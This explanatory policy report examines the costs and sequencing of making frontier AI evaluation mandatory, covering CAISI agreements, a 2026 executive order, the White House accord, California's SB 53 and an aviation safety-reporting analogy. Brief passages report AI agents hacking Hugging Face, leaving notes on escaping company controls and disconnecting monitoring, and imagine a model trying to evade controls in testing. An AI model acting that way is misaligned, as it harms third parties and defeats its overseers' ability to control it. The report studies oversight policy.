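# Moving from voluntary to mandatory evaluation of frontier AI: transition costs and sequencing

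## What is voluntary evaluation of frontier AI, and what would a mandate change?

Frontier AI evaluation means testing the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually before release, to find out what they can do and what harm they might cause. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, but each law or policy sets its own threshold. In the United States and the United Kingdom, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let governments and outside organisations test their models under voluntary agreements. No national statute in either country requires them to do so. Bills in Congress would make testing a legal duty, and the European Union and some American states have already legislated on parts of it. Moving from voluntary to mandatory testing takes time and money. It also requires deciding what must be in place before a duty can start, which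 duties should start first, and what happens to agreements and models that predate the law.

### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, to measure a model's hacking capability, evaluators connect it to a closed computer network with known weaknesses, set it a goal such as reading a protected file, and count how often it succeeds. To study its behaviour, they watch whether it keeps to the task or also attacks machines outside the task. To test its safeguards, they pose as malicious users and try to get past its refusals.

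These tests can produce very different results for the same model, since a model capable of hacking may refuse nearly every request to hack. If it refuses every request, evaluators learn little about capabilities that someone else may later find a way to use. Developers therefore often give government testers a version with the safeguards reduced or removed.

Developers do most testing themselves. Their staff know the model best and have full access to it, but the company also wants to release it. A third-party evaluator, such as the California research non-profit METR, is an organisation outside both the developer and the government that tests models or reviews risk assessments. It depends on the developer for access and sometimes for money. Government evaluators can add classified knowledge, for instance about how foreign states attack computer networks, which developers and third parties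 cannot lawfully see without clearance.

An audit is an outside check on whether a developer followed its own safety framework or the law. Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. An evaluator would run those tests, while an auditor would check the records to see whether the company ran them before release and acted on the results. A company can pass an audit with a dangerous model if its framework is weak, or fail one with a harmless model.

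### The voluntary regime in late 2026

In a voluntary regime, developers evaluate their models under company policies, public pledges or agreements that they may leave without legal penalty. The present regime developed in stages, starting with companies' own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company will test for, the level at which each calls for stronger protection, and what that protection will be. The company writes and interprets its own framework and can amend it.

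The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the American government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Its main subjects are still cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

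OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI since 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements provide for tests before public release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research, and they allow testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

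The five companies are not the whole industry, and Meta was absent from the May announcement. The earlier agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the testing, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI was not established by statute either. Tom's Hardware reported in May that lawmakers had drafted legislation to give the centre a permanent basis in law, but that none had passed.

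CAISI's position within the government has since shifted. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the May agreements carry the older name. The Information reported that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director (relayed by CNA in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). On 8 November the Associated Press described the centre's officials as reporting informally to a White House office (carried by PBS News as *AP sources*, 2026). The AP also reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). A statute that named CAISI as the tester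 would have to specify whom it answers to.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does comparable work in Britain. It tests models from leading developers, some before release. It has no statutory power to demand access, so its testing also depends on the developers' consent.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled, deals mostly with defending computer systems. Section 3 covers model testing, but only for cyber capabilities.

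Section 3(a) gave a group of departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process (a secret set of tests that yields comparable scores) and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work. The text gives NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role.

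Under Section 3(b), a developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "trusted partners", which may receive the model well before the public does. A developer that offers only a week of access still meets the order's terms. The developer can also work with officials to select the trusted partners, with the security of critical infrastructure in mind.

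Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, releasing or distributing new models. The text sets no penalty for refusing evaluation, and a high score does not bar a model's release. The administration chose this approach only a month after Tom's Hardware noted reports that it was considering a mandatory pre-release review by executive order, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model.

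Even so, the clause governs only how agencies may read section 3. Congress remains free to legislate, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies hold under other laws. The Congressional Research Service lists, among the administration's other approaches, a case in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The order therefore leaves open whether the federal government can stop a model by some other route. Section 5 also denies any party a right to enforce the order in court against the United States, so a developer that fears a leak of its model would need a separate contract or another law to protect it.

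The administration finished the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three sources told Axios that it planned to give the details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process, and the threshold is also classified. The framework is not classified, but a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) defended withholding it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

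Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefings. According to their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either of these last two conditions. During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could access it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version for public release, which makes the test more representative but leaves less time to change the model afterwards.

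On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to adopt "super intelligence" as its new term for AI, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The signatories committed to four layers of control. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks it as well. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The outside assessor's task is closer to an audit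 than an evaluation because it examines the company's controls. The two can overlap, since an assessor may well have to test a model to find out whether the controls catch problems.

The accord's standards have no legal force, though Trump called them "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The accord imposes no penalties and designates no agency to supervise compliance (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*). It also does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what method the auditor should use, or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

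When officials met the companies again on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date.

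An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but sits inside the developer, and so can follow a model as it develops. Outside evaluators usually get a finished or nearly finished model for a fixed period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Anthropic committed to them without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged that his company would match the commitment, though no statute enforces either company's pledge.

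### Five choices inside the word "mandatory"

Under a mandatory regime, the law requires evaluation and penalises refusal. People who favour mandatory testing may still want entirely different laws, because a legislature has five separate choices to make.

Developers can currently decide, model by model, whether to have a model tested. The Congressional Research Service identified three possible sources of gaps in the June order: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. A legal duty would close only the first gap, because a statute can also have narrow criteria or a short review. Its drafters must still specify which models it covers and whether the duty applies before training ends, before the company uses the model internally, before trusted partners receive it, or before the public does.

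The law can leave testing to the developer, require an outside evaluator, or assign it to a government body. If it requires an outside evaluator, it must also settle who chooses and pays them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that companies should remain free to choose an auditor without a government licence, because this avoids the usual problems of licensing. The National Law Review accepts that an auditor chosen by the company can do meaningful work, but argues that the work's credibility depends on safeguards for the auditor's independence.

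Government testing has its own independence problem. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that under the June order the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres do not depend on developers' money, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and resources.

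A developer may disclose evaluation results to its board, a regulator, selected partners or the public. The accord sends reports only to a board committee. Publication lets outsiders check the developer's claims, but the details of a successful attack can also help attackers. Disclosure to government alone also carries a risk, as the Congressional Research Service warns that a store of sensitive model details in federal systems could itself become a target.

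The law currently sets no penalty for refusing a test. The Cato Institute discusses a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that breaks its public commitments under the accord. If that is right, the accord has more legal weight than its text suggests. But the FTC could not use this theory against a company that never made such commitments. Under a mandate, that company too could face fines or other sanctions for refusing.

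A mandate does not necessarily include blocking power, the legal authority to stop, delay or reverse a model's release. A law can require tests and fine developers who refuse them, but still allow the release of a model with alarming results. It can also prohibit release until an agency approves the model, in which case the law needs a rule for what happens if the agency does not finish in time.

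The table compares the voluntary regime with two hypothetical mandates, which both require testing but differ in almost every other respect. The test-and-report mandate closely resembles a law that the National Law Review describes as a possible result of the accord, which would require independent assessment under minimum standards set by regulators. Section 3(c) of the June order withholds authority for the kind of regime the licensing mandate would create.

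| Choice | Voluntary regime, late 2026 | Test-and-report mandate | Licensing mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is testing required? | No | Yes, before release | Yes, before release |
| Who tests? | The developer, evaluators it invites, and government bodies by agreement | An outside evaluator that the developer chooses and pays | A government agency |
| What does the developer disclose? | What it has agreed or chooses to share | Full report to a regulator, summary to the public | Model access and all test results to the agency |
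| What follows refusal? | No legal penalty | A fine | A fine, and no licence |
| Can anyone block release? | Nobody, under these arrangements | Nobody | The agency, by withholding the licence |

Actual laws can combine features from different columns. For instance, a legislature might assign testing to a government agency without giving it any power over release.

### Transition costs and standing costs

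Each of these choices has a standing cost and a transition cost. The standing cost is the recurring cost of complying with the regime once it is running. The transition cost comes from switching to that regime from the present arrangements, and would not arise if either had been in place throughout.

Suppose a developer gives CAISI a model in March under its agreement, and ten engineers spend two weeks supporting the tests. In April a statute takes effect that requires the same tests under an official procedure. The model is due out in May, so the engineers spend another two weeks repeating the work. Those extra two weeks are a transition cost, because one round of tests would have been enough if the agreement had continued or if the statute had already applied in March. The two weeks the engineers spend on each later model are a standing cost.

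Some expenses are partly a cost of the mandate and partly a cost of the transition. If the statute also requires a secure test room, the developer would have needed it under a permanent mandate too, so its ordinary price is a one-off cost of the mandate. Only the extra the developer pays to have it ready by April is a transition cost.

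## What does the changeover itself cost, and who pays?

No published study measures the cost of moving frontier AI testing from voluntary agreements to a legal duty. Existing estimates cover the cost of complying with a law once it applies. The changeover adds five burdens. Developers have to rework internal policies and contracts to comply with the law, operate under two regimes for a time, and decide what to build before the rules are settled. Scarce evaluators spend time helping to write rules and filling in forms instead of testing. Developers may also become less frank once an enforcement agency or a court can use their findings against them. Developers bear most of the first three burdens, while the last two fall largely on the public, because fewer tests take place or officials learn less from them.

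### Published estimates

The US Chamber of Commerce has put the cost of an AI audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of an AI accountability report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cites both this estimate and the Certification Working Group's view that audit costs are modest compared with what companies spend on development. Both may be right, depending on the company's size. A $300,000 audit would take 10 per cent of annual revenue at a start-up earning $3 million, but 0.06 per cent at a company earning $500 million, the level at which California's frontier AI law applies in full.

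Few estimates separate one-off costs from recurring ones, but Andrea Renda and colleagues did so in a 2021 study for the European Commission, which was then preparing the EU AI Act. They estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Their estimates cover high-risk products such as recruitment software, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of testing a frontier model for hacking ability. Even the one-off set-up cost comes mostly from the mandate itself rather than from the changeover.

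Compliance estimates are also "notoriously unreliable", according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute. The paper instead uses three chatbots, prompted to act as compliance officers, to estimate the hours companies would need under new California privacy rules and a federal reporting rule, both in the first year and afterwards. The results are guesses by language models, but separating the first year from later years helps identify one-off costs. If a company spends $3 million in the first year and $1 million in each later year, its one-off cost is about $2 million, though only part of that may be a transition cost.

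Governments pay to change over too. A fiscal analysis for the California Legislature listed an "unknown but potentially significant" cost for enforcing the whistleblower protections in the state's frontier AI bill. According to the analysis, the state would also use contract workers for some of its work because the bill allowed so little time. If contractors cost more than permanent staff, the difference is a transition cost that a slower timetable would have avoided.

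### Converting policies and contracts

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. Many developers already had such a document. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first in 2023 and 11 other companies followed. The new element was the penalty, a fine of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that breaks its own framework (Morrison Foerster, *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation*, 2025).

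A company's voluntary policy can mix firm promises with aims, open questions and plans that depend on what competitors do. Once the state can fine the company for breaking the policy, the company's lawyers have to decide which sentences are promises, whether staff could prove they kept them, and whether the policy uses terms as the statute defines them.

Anthropic dealt with this by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published on 19 December 2025. It explained in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Anthropic was the first major developer to set out its plans for the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

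The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control over them. It describes how Anthropic sorts models into tiers by capability, what protections follow, how the company guards model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it responds to incidents. Anthropic wrote that much of this grew out of practices it had followed for years, which suggests that the conversion changed the paperwork more than the testing. By July 2026 Anthropic had also listed harmful manipulation among the framework's subjects. The European rules address manipulation too, so Anthropic may now be using the same document to comply with laws from more than one legislature.

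The two documents then diverged. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. As Williams and Freund note, the rewrite also removed radiological and nuclear risks, though the compliance framework still covers them. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its legal framework within 30 days. If Anthropic had kept a single document, it might have had to do this several times in five months. Keeping the documents separate also lets the company use its own vocabulary in the voluntary policy. In a footnote to the July version, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such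 as California's, in separate compliance documents.

Anthropic must maintain two documents, and its staff must know which one applies where the documents differ. The December announcement gave no figure for staff time or legal fees.

Keeping voluntary commitments separate from the legally required framework also limits what the law can secure. SB 53's fine for breaking a framework covers only the commitments in that framework. The statute specifies the subjects a framework must address, but the company decides how much to promise on each. A developer can therefore keep its most ambitious promises in a voluntary document and withdraw them without penalty. This weakens Anthropic's argument that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows.

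OpenAI ran into a different problem when its existing policy became legally binding. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it said this model lacked. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found the wording clear.

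Under the old regime the dispute would have put only OpenAI's reputation at risk, but after January the company also faced possible fines. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had put its misalignment safeguards in place, this time for models it used internally. The Midas Project had argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. If that is right, a few days of drafting might have spared the company months of argument, though a lawyer reviewing the framework in 2025 would have had to guess which sentence would cause trouble.

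The changeover also affects contracts. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* advises employers that buy AI systems to ask their suppliers about compliance with SB 53, and expects suppliers to repeat the law's disclosures in their own documents. Customers whom the law does not regulate therefore bear some of the negotiating cost. For developers, the National Law Review's checklist includes deciding whether the company is covered by the law, setting up a procedure for reporting incidents on time, and revising whistleblower policies. Most of this work is done once, but the company has to keep checking whether it is covered, and Morrison Foerster notes that the relevant employees must acknowledge a notice of their rights every year.

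### Running two regimes at once

A new legal duty seldom replaces the old arrangements on the day it starts. Government testers may want to continue under their existing agreements while a regulator sets up its own procedure, and a developer may have to comply with laws from several legislatures at once. The cost of the changeover depends on how much of one evaluation counts towards another.

Suppose an evaluation costs *c* under either regime, and the developer can reuse a share *r* of the work for the second. Each release while both regimes apply then costs an extra (1 − *r*)*c*. As an invented example, if an evaluation costs $2 million and the developer can reuse 60 per cent of it, the second regime adds $800,000 per release, or $3.2 million over four releases. If the regulator accepted more of the earlier evidence and the reusable share rose to 90 per cent, the extra cost for all four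 releases would fall to $800,000.

The formula applies when both regimes test for the same things and differ only in procedure, such as which version of the model they require or what form of results they accept. If the new law also requires tests on a new subject, those tests are part of the mandate's ongoing cost. Reusing results also costs money, because someone has to rewrite them and check that they still hold for the final model.

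Nobody has published a measured value of *r*, but the duties overlap a good deal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared nine American, European and voluntary frameworks and found four duties in all of them: adopting a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. Williams and Freund judge that the periodic Risk Reports required by Anthropic's voluntary policy are broadly consistent with the reports due under SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. A company could probably reuse much of the analysis in its voluntary reports, even if each authority wants its own format.

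Differences in detail reduce the saving. California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours from a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The European code sets deadlines of two, five, ten or fifteen days, depending on the harm. CSIS found that American frameworks generally require developers to keep records for the life of the model plus five years, while the EU AI Act requires ten years. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ training operations and California's rules at 10²⁶, so a model between the two thresholds can face the EU duties but not California's.

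A developer can simplify compliance by following the strictest rule everywhere, reporting every incident within the shortest deadline and keeping every record for the longest period. This saves the cost of running parallel procedures, but it means doing more than most of the laws require. It also doesn't work where rules differ in kind. For example, Illinois has approved a bill that requires third-party evaluation, while California only asks developers to disclose whether they used it.

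Large companies can spread the fixed part of these costs over more revenue. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, called for the law to go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI also had reason to show regulators that it took safety seriously, because its models had recently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The law's $500 million revenue threshold protects start-ups from its heaviest duties. A stricter version would be hardest on competitors just above the threshold, which would face the same duties as OpenAI with far less money.

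Legislatures can reduce duplication before the overlap begins. Commenters told NTIA that a shared board could develop standards for risk assessment once, so that auditors and agencies would not each have to pay for their own. Common standards raise *r* in the formula, but they cannot remove direct conflicts between old and new law, which need separate rules.

### Investing before the rules are settled

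Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the standard theory of investment under uncertainty in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They observe that a company can often postpone an investment but cannot recover the money once it is spent. The chance to invest later therefore resembles a financial option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to buy something, and investing today uses up that option. The company should invest at once only if the project is worth more than its price plus the value of waiting for better information.

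Suppose a developer is considering building a secure room where government staff could test its models. The room would cost $10 million, and the company could not resell it. In a year, the legislature will either require testing on the developer's premises, which would make the room worth $16 million to the company, or allow remote testing, which would make it worth only $6 million. The two outcomes are equally likely. These numbers are invented.

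Waiting has an expected gain of $3 million, because the company can then build only if the strict rule is adopted, gaining $6 million, and otherwise spend nothing. Building now has an expected gain of $1 million, the average value of $11 million minus the $10 million cost, which is enough to justify building by the usual rule of thumb. But because waiting gains $2 million more, the company should build today only if a year without the room would cost it more than that.

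That $2 million is the chance of the lenient rule, one half, multiplied by the $4 million the company would lose if it had already built. The gain under the strict rule doesn't affect the result, since the company can collect it either way. A legislature that wants companies to prepare early should therefore reduce what they lose by preparing for the wrong rule, for instance by promising to accept any room built to a published interim standard.

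Frontier AI law has given companies several reasons to wait. For example, in 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, that developers report regularly to the government. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025. A company that had already built a system for this reporting would have had to find another use for it.

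State legislators have also added and dropped requirements for third-party evaluation. According to CSIS, California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. New York's RAISE Act began with such a requirement and lost it after fierce opposition, while the Illinois bill kept it. A developer that signed a long contract with an outside evaluator in July 2025 would have paid for evaluations that California ended up not requiring, though the contract might still have been useful once Illinois acted. In December 2025, a federal executive order added to the uncertainty by setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

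*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published more than a year after SB 53 passed, still treats central questions of implementation as open. They include which companies the policy should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. A legislature might leave such questions open because, as the report explains, rules that arrive too early can entrench ineffective policies. Settling the rules quickly gives companies less reason to wait, but raises the risk that they will invest in the wrong tests.

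Evidence from other fields supports the theory. Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion found in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016) that American companies invest less when uncertainty about government policy is high, and that the effect is stronger where investments are harder to reverse. No comparable study covers spending on AI evaluation. The effect there may be smaller, because much of the money goes to skilled staff and general testing software, which a developer can use under almost any rule. The theory applies better to spending on secure buildings and long contracts.

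Third-party evaluators also have to decide whether to wait, and they have less money to fall back on. A small non-profit that hires ten specialists for a mandate that never passes may have to dismiss them. If it waits and the mandate passes, there will be too few evaluators at the start, and developers and the public will bear the delay.

### Taking evaluators away from testing

Someone who can design a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons can also tell a legislature what such a test should contain. During a changeover, governments need the same people to do both jobs, and also to answer consultations, train new staff, and document methods that only a few researchers knew. The main loss is the testing these people would otherwise have done, which does not appear in any compliance budget.

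The European code provides some evidence of a shortage of evaluators. It requires third-party evaluation but excuses a developer that cannot find suitable experts, according to CSIS. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that it can't yet submit more of its Risk Reports to outside review because no well-established organisations exist to do it. They reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. Developers benefit from describing evaluators as scarce, since scarcity excuses them from scrutiny, but the code's drafters evidently thought the problem real enough to provide for it.

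The people who write the rules also come from a small group. CSIS notes that Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of a working group on the European code and a co-author of the report that California based its law on. *Trust but Verify* has an author from Transluce, which develops tools for examining AI systems. Another author, Michael Chen, has since moved from Oxford to the California Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. These examples show only that the groups overlap. No one has published figures for how many hours evaluators spend on rule-writing, or how many tests they would have run in that time.

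In his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's voluntary policy, warns that rigid commitments can also take safety-minded employees away from their most important work and encourage people to meet the letter of a requirement rather than its purpose. In computer security, for example, he says the old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model. He worries that the company therefore neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

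Karnofsky had pushed for a more flexible policy for about a year, so he was defending his own decision. But he also says the old policy made many departments work together to stop users from getting around the model's refusals to help with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without it. All of this happened under a voluntary policy, so any detailed commitment diverts some effort for as long as it is in force, whether or not the law requires it.

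The changeover adds the work of writing the rules and learning to apply them. This work should shrink once standards settle, but it may not disappear. Fisher Phillips notes that California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year, and each review will need expert advice. Until the work shrinks, it also adds to backlogs at government evaluators, which can delay releases. NTIA's commenters suggested that industry associations or governments could help companies with compliance. This would save each developer from working out the same answers, although the helpers would need some of the same expertise.

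### Losing candour

A developer can now show government testers more than their agreement requires. It might describe a test that failed for reasons nobody understands, or a model that tried to get round a control and was stopped. The testers learn what to look for, and the developer gets advice. Critics of mandates fear that this exchange will end once an agency can punish what it finds. They worry that lawyers will review each document before it leaves the company, and that the company will hand over only what the statute lists.

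The argument rests on a calculation that a company could make for each finding. Sharing brings a benefit *b*, such as useful advice, and a probability *p* that someone will use the finding against the company, at a loss *L*. The company volunteers the finding if *b* is greater than *p* × *L*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the advice is worth $100,000 and the probability is 2 per cent. If the worst outcome is a fine of $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000 and the company shares the finding. If the finding could help a plaintiff win $50 million, the expected loss is $1 million and the company withholds it. Private lawsuits may therefore discourage candour more than a capped fine does.

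Even if this is right, officials might not learn less overall, because a mandate sets a minimum for every developer, including companies that now share nothing. Officials would lose only what the most open companies used to volunteer beyond that minimum. Whether they learn more or less overall depends on how much the statute requires and how open those companies were. The latter is hard for outsiders to judge because the current agreements are confidential.

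Anthropic's experience suggests that companies are less candid whenever a finding has expensive consequences, whether or not a law is involved. Under its old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability level would have triggered costly protections or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company saw this as an incentive not to declare it. The new policy attaches fewer automatic consequences to a finding, which should make it easier to be honest but also means the finding has less effect.

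The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives lawyers a reason for caution. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. This admission was useful to outsiders, but it weakened the company's legal position because the Midas Project was arguing that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy. Another company might leave such an admission out of its next report.

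State attorneys general have since shown that they will act on information that becomes public. In August 2026 a group of them wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quoted accounts of an agent that had left notes on how to escape the company's controls, and of earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. Citing "facts already in the public record", they warned that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. Some of those facts came from unnamed people familiar with the company's practices, so the letter is poor evidence that voluntary disclosure to a tester leads to prosecution. But consumer-protection law already exposed developers to enforcement before any testing mandate, so keeping testing voluntary would not remove that risk.

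The usual reply to the candour argument is that a legislature can protect the information it compels. SB 53 does this in part. It exempts incident reports from public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymous annual summaries, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). This keeps reports from competitors and journalists but does not give the company immunity from the attorney general. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, so officials do not depend entirely on the company's willingness to talk. Commenters suggested another form of protection to NTIA, which would let auditors ask only specific questions instead of obtaining all the underlying data. The company would risk less, but the auditor would be less likely to find a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

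### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has had legal protection for voluntary reports for half a century. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots and can suspend their licences, and aircraft operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. Within this mandatory regime, the Aviation Safety Reporting System takes voluntary reports of mistakes and near misses.

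On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach some six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In response, the FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could ground them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over receiving and analysing the reports.

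For example, a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude can report the mistake to NASA. NASA's analysts may call the pilot for details. They then remove the pilot's name and send back the identifying part of the form as a dated receipt. Federal rules bar the FAA from using the report in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake from radar and finds that the pilot broke a rule, it still waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days and the violation was inadvertent. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence, and it excludes pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

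Pilots therefore must still fly at the right altitude, and the FAA can still investigate them. Only the report and the penalty for an honest mistake are treated differently. NASA has collected more than two million reports on these terms and has used them to warn the FAA and the industry about hazards. Mandatory rules evidently don't have to reduce sharing to the legal minimum.

The system provides weaker evidence about how much the protection itself achieves. Nobody has compared pilots who have the protection with similar pilots who lack it. Reporting is also voluntary, and NASA cautions that the number of reports cannot show how often a problem occurs. Some pilots may report mainly to obtain the waiver, though their reports can still contain useful information.

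Two features would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides that pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies build frontier models, and a description of a model's behaviour may be enough to identify its developer. A company also has more at stake than a pilot who could lose a licence, since a report could affect its share price or help a competitor. The FAA's programme for recorded flight data may be a closer precedent, because airlines rather than individuals share the information. The FAA agrees not to use data from an approved programme against the airline, except in cases of crime or deliberate wrongdoing.

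A version for AI could require companies to report serious incidents and protect voluntary reports of near misses, such as a model that tried to reach an outside computer during a test and failed. Reporting the attack on Hugging Face would be mandatory, as reporting a crash is in aviation. The body that received the voluntary reports would need to be separate from the one that imposes fines. CAISI cannot fine developers today, so it could receive those reports, as NASA does in aviation, but a statute that also made it the enforcer would recreate the problem the FAA had in 1975.

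## What must exist before evaluation can be required?

Mandatory evaluation cannot work without agreed test methods, legal definitions, access to the models, qualified evaluators and a secure place to test. These prerequisites also depend on one another. Officials cannot set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability until they can measure that ability, and they cannot certify evaluators until they know which tests an evaluator should be able to run.

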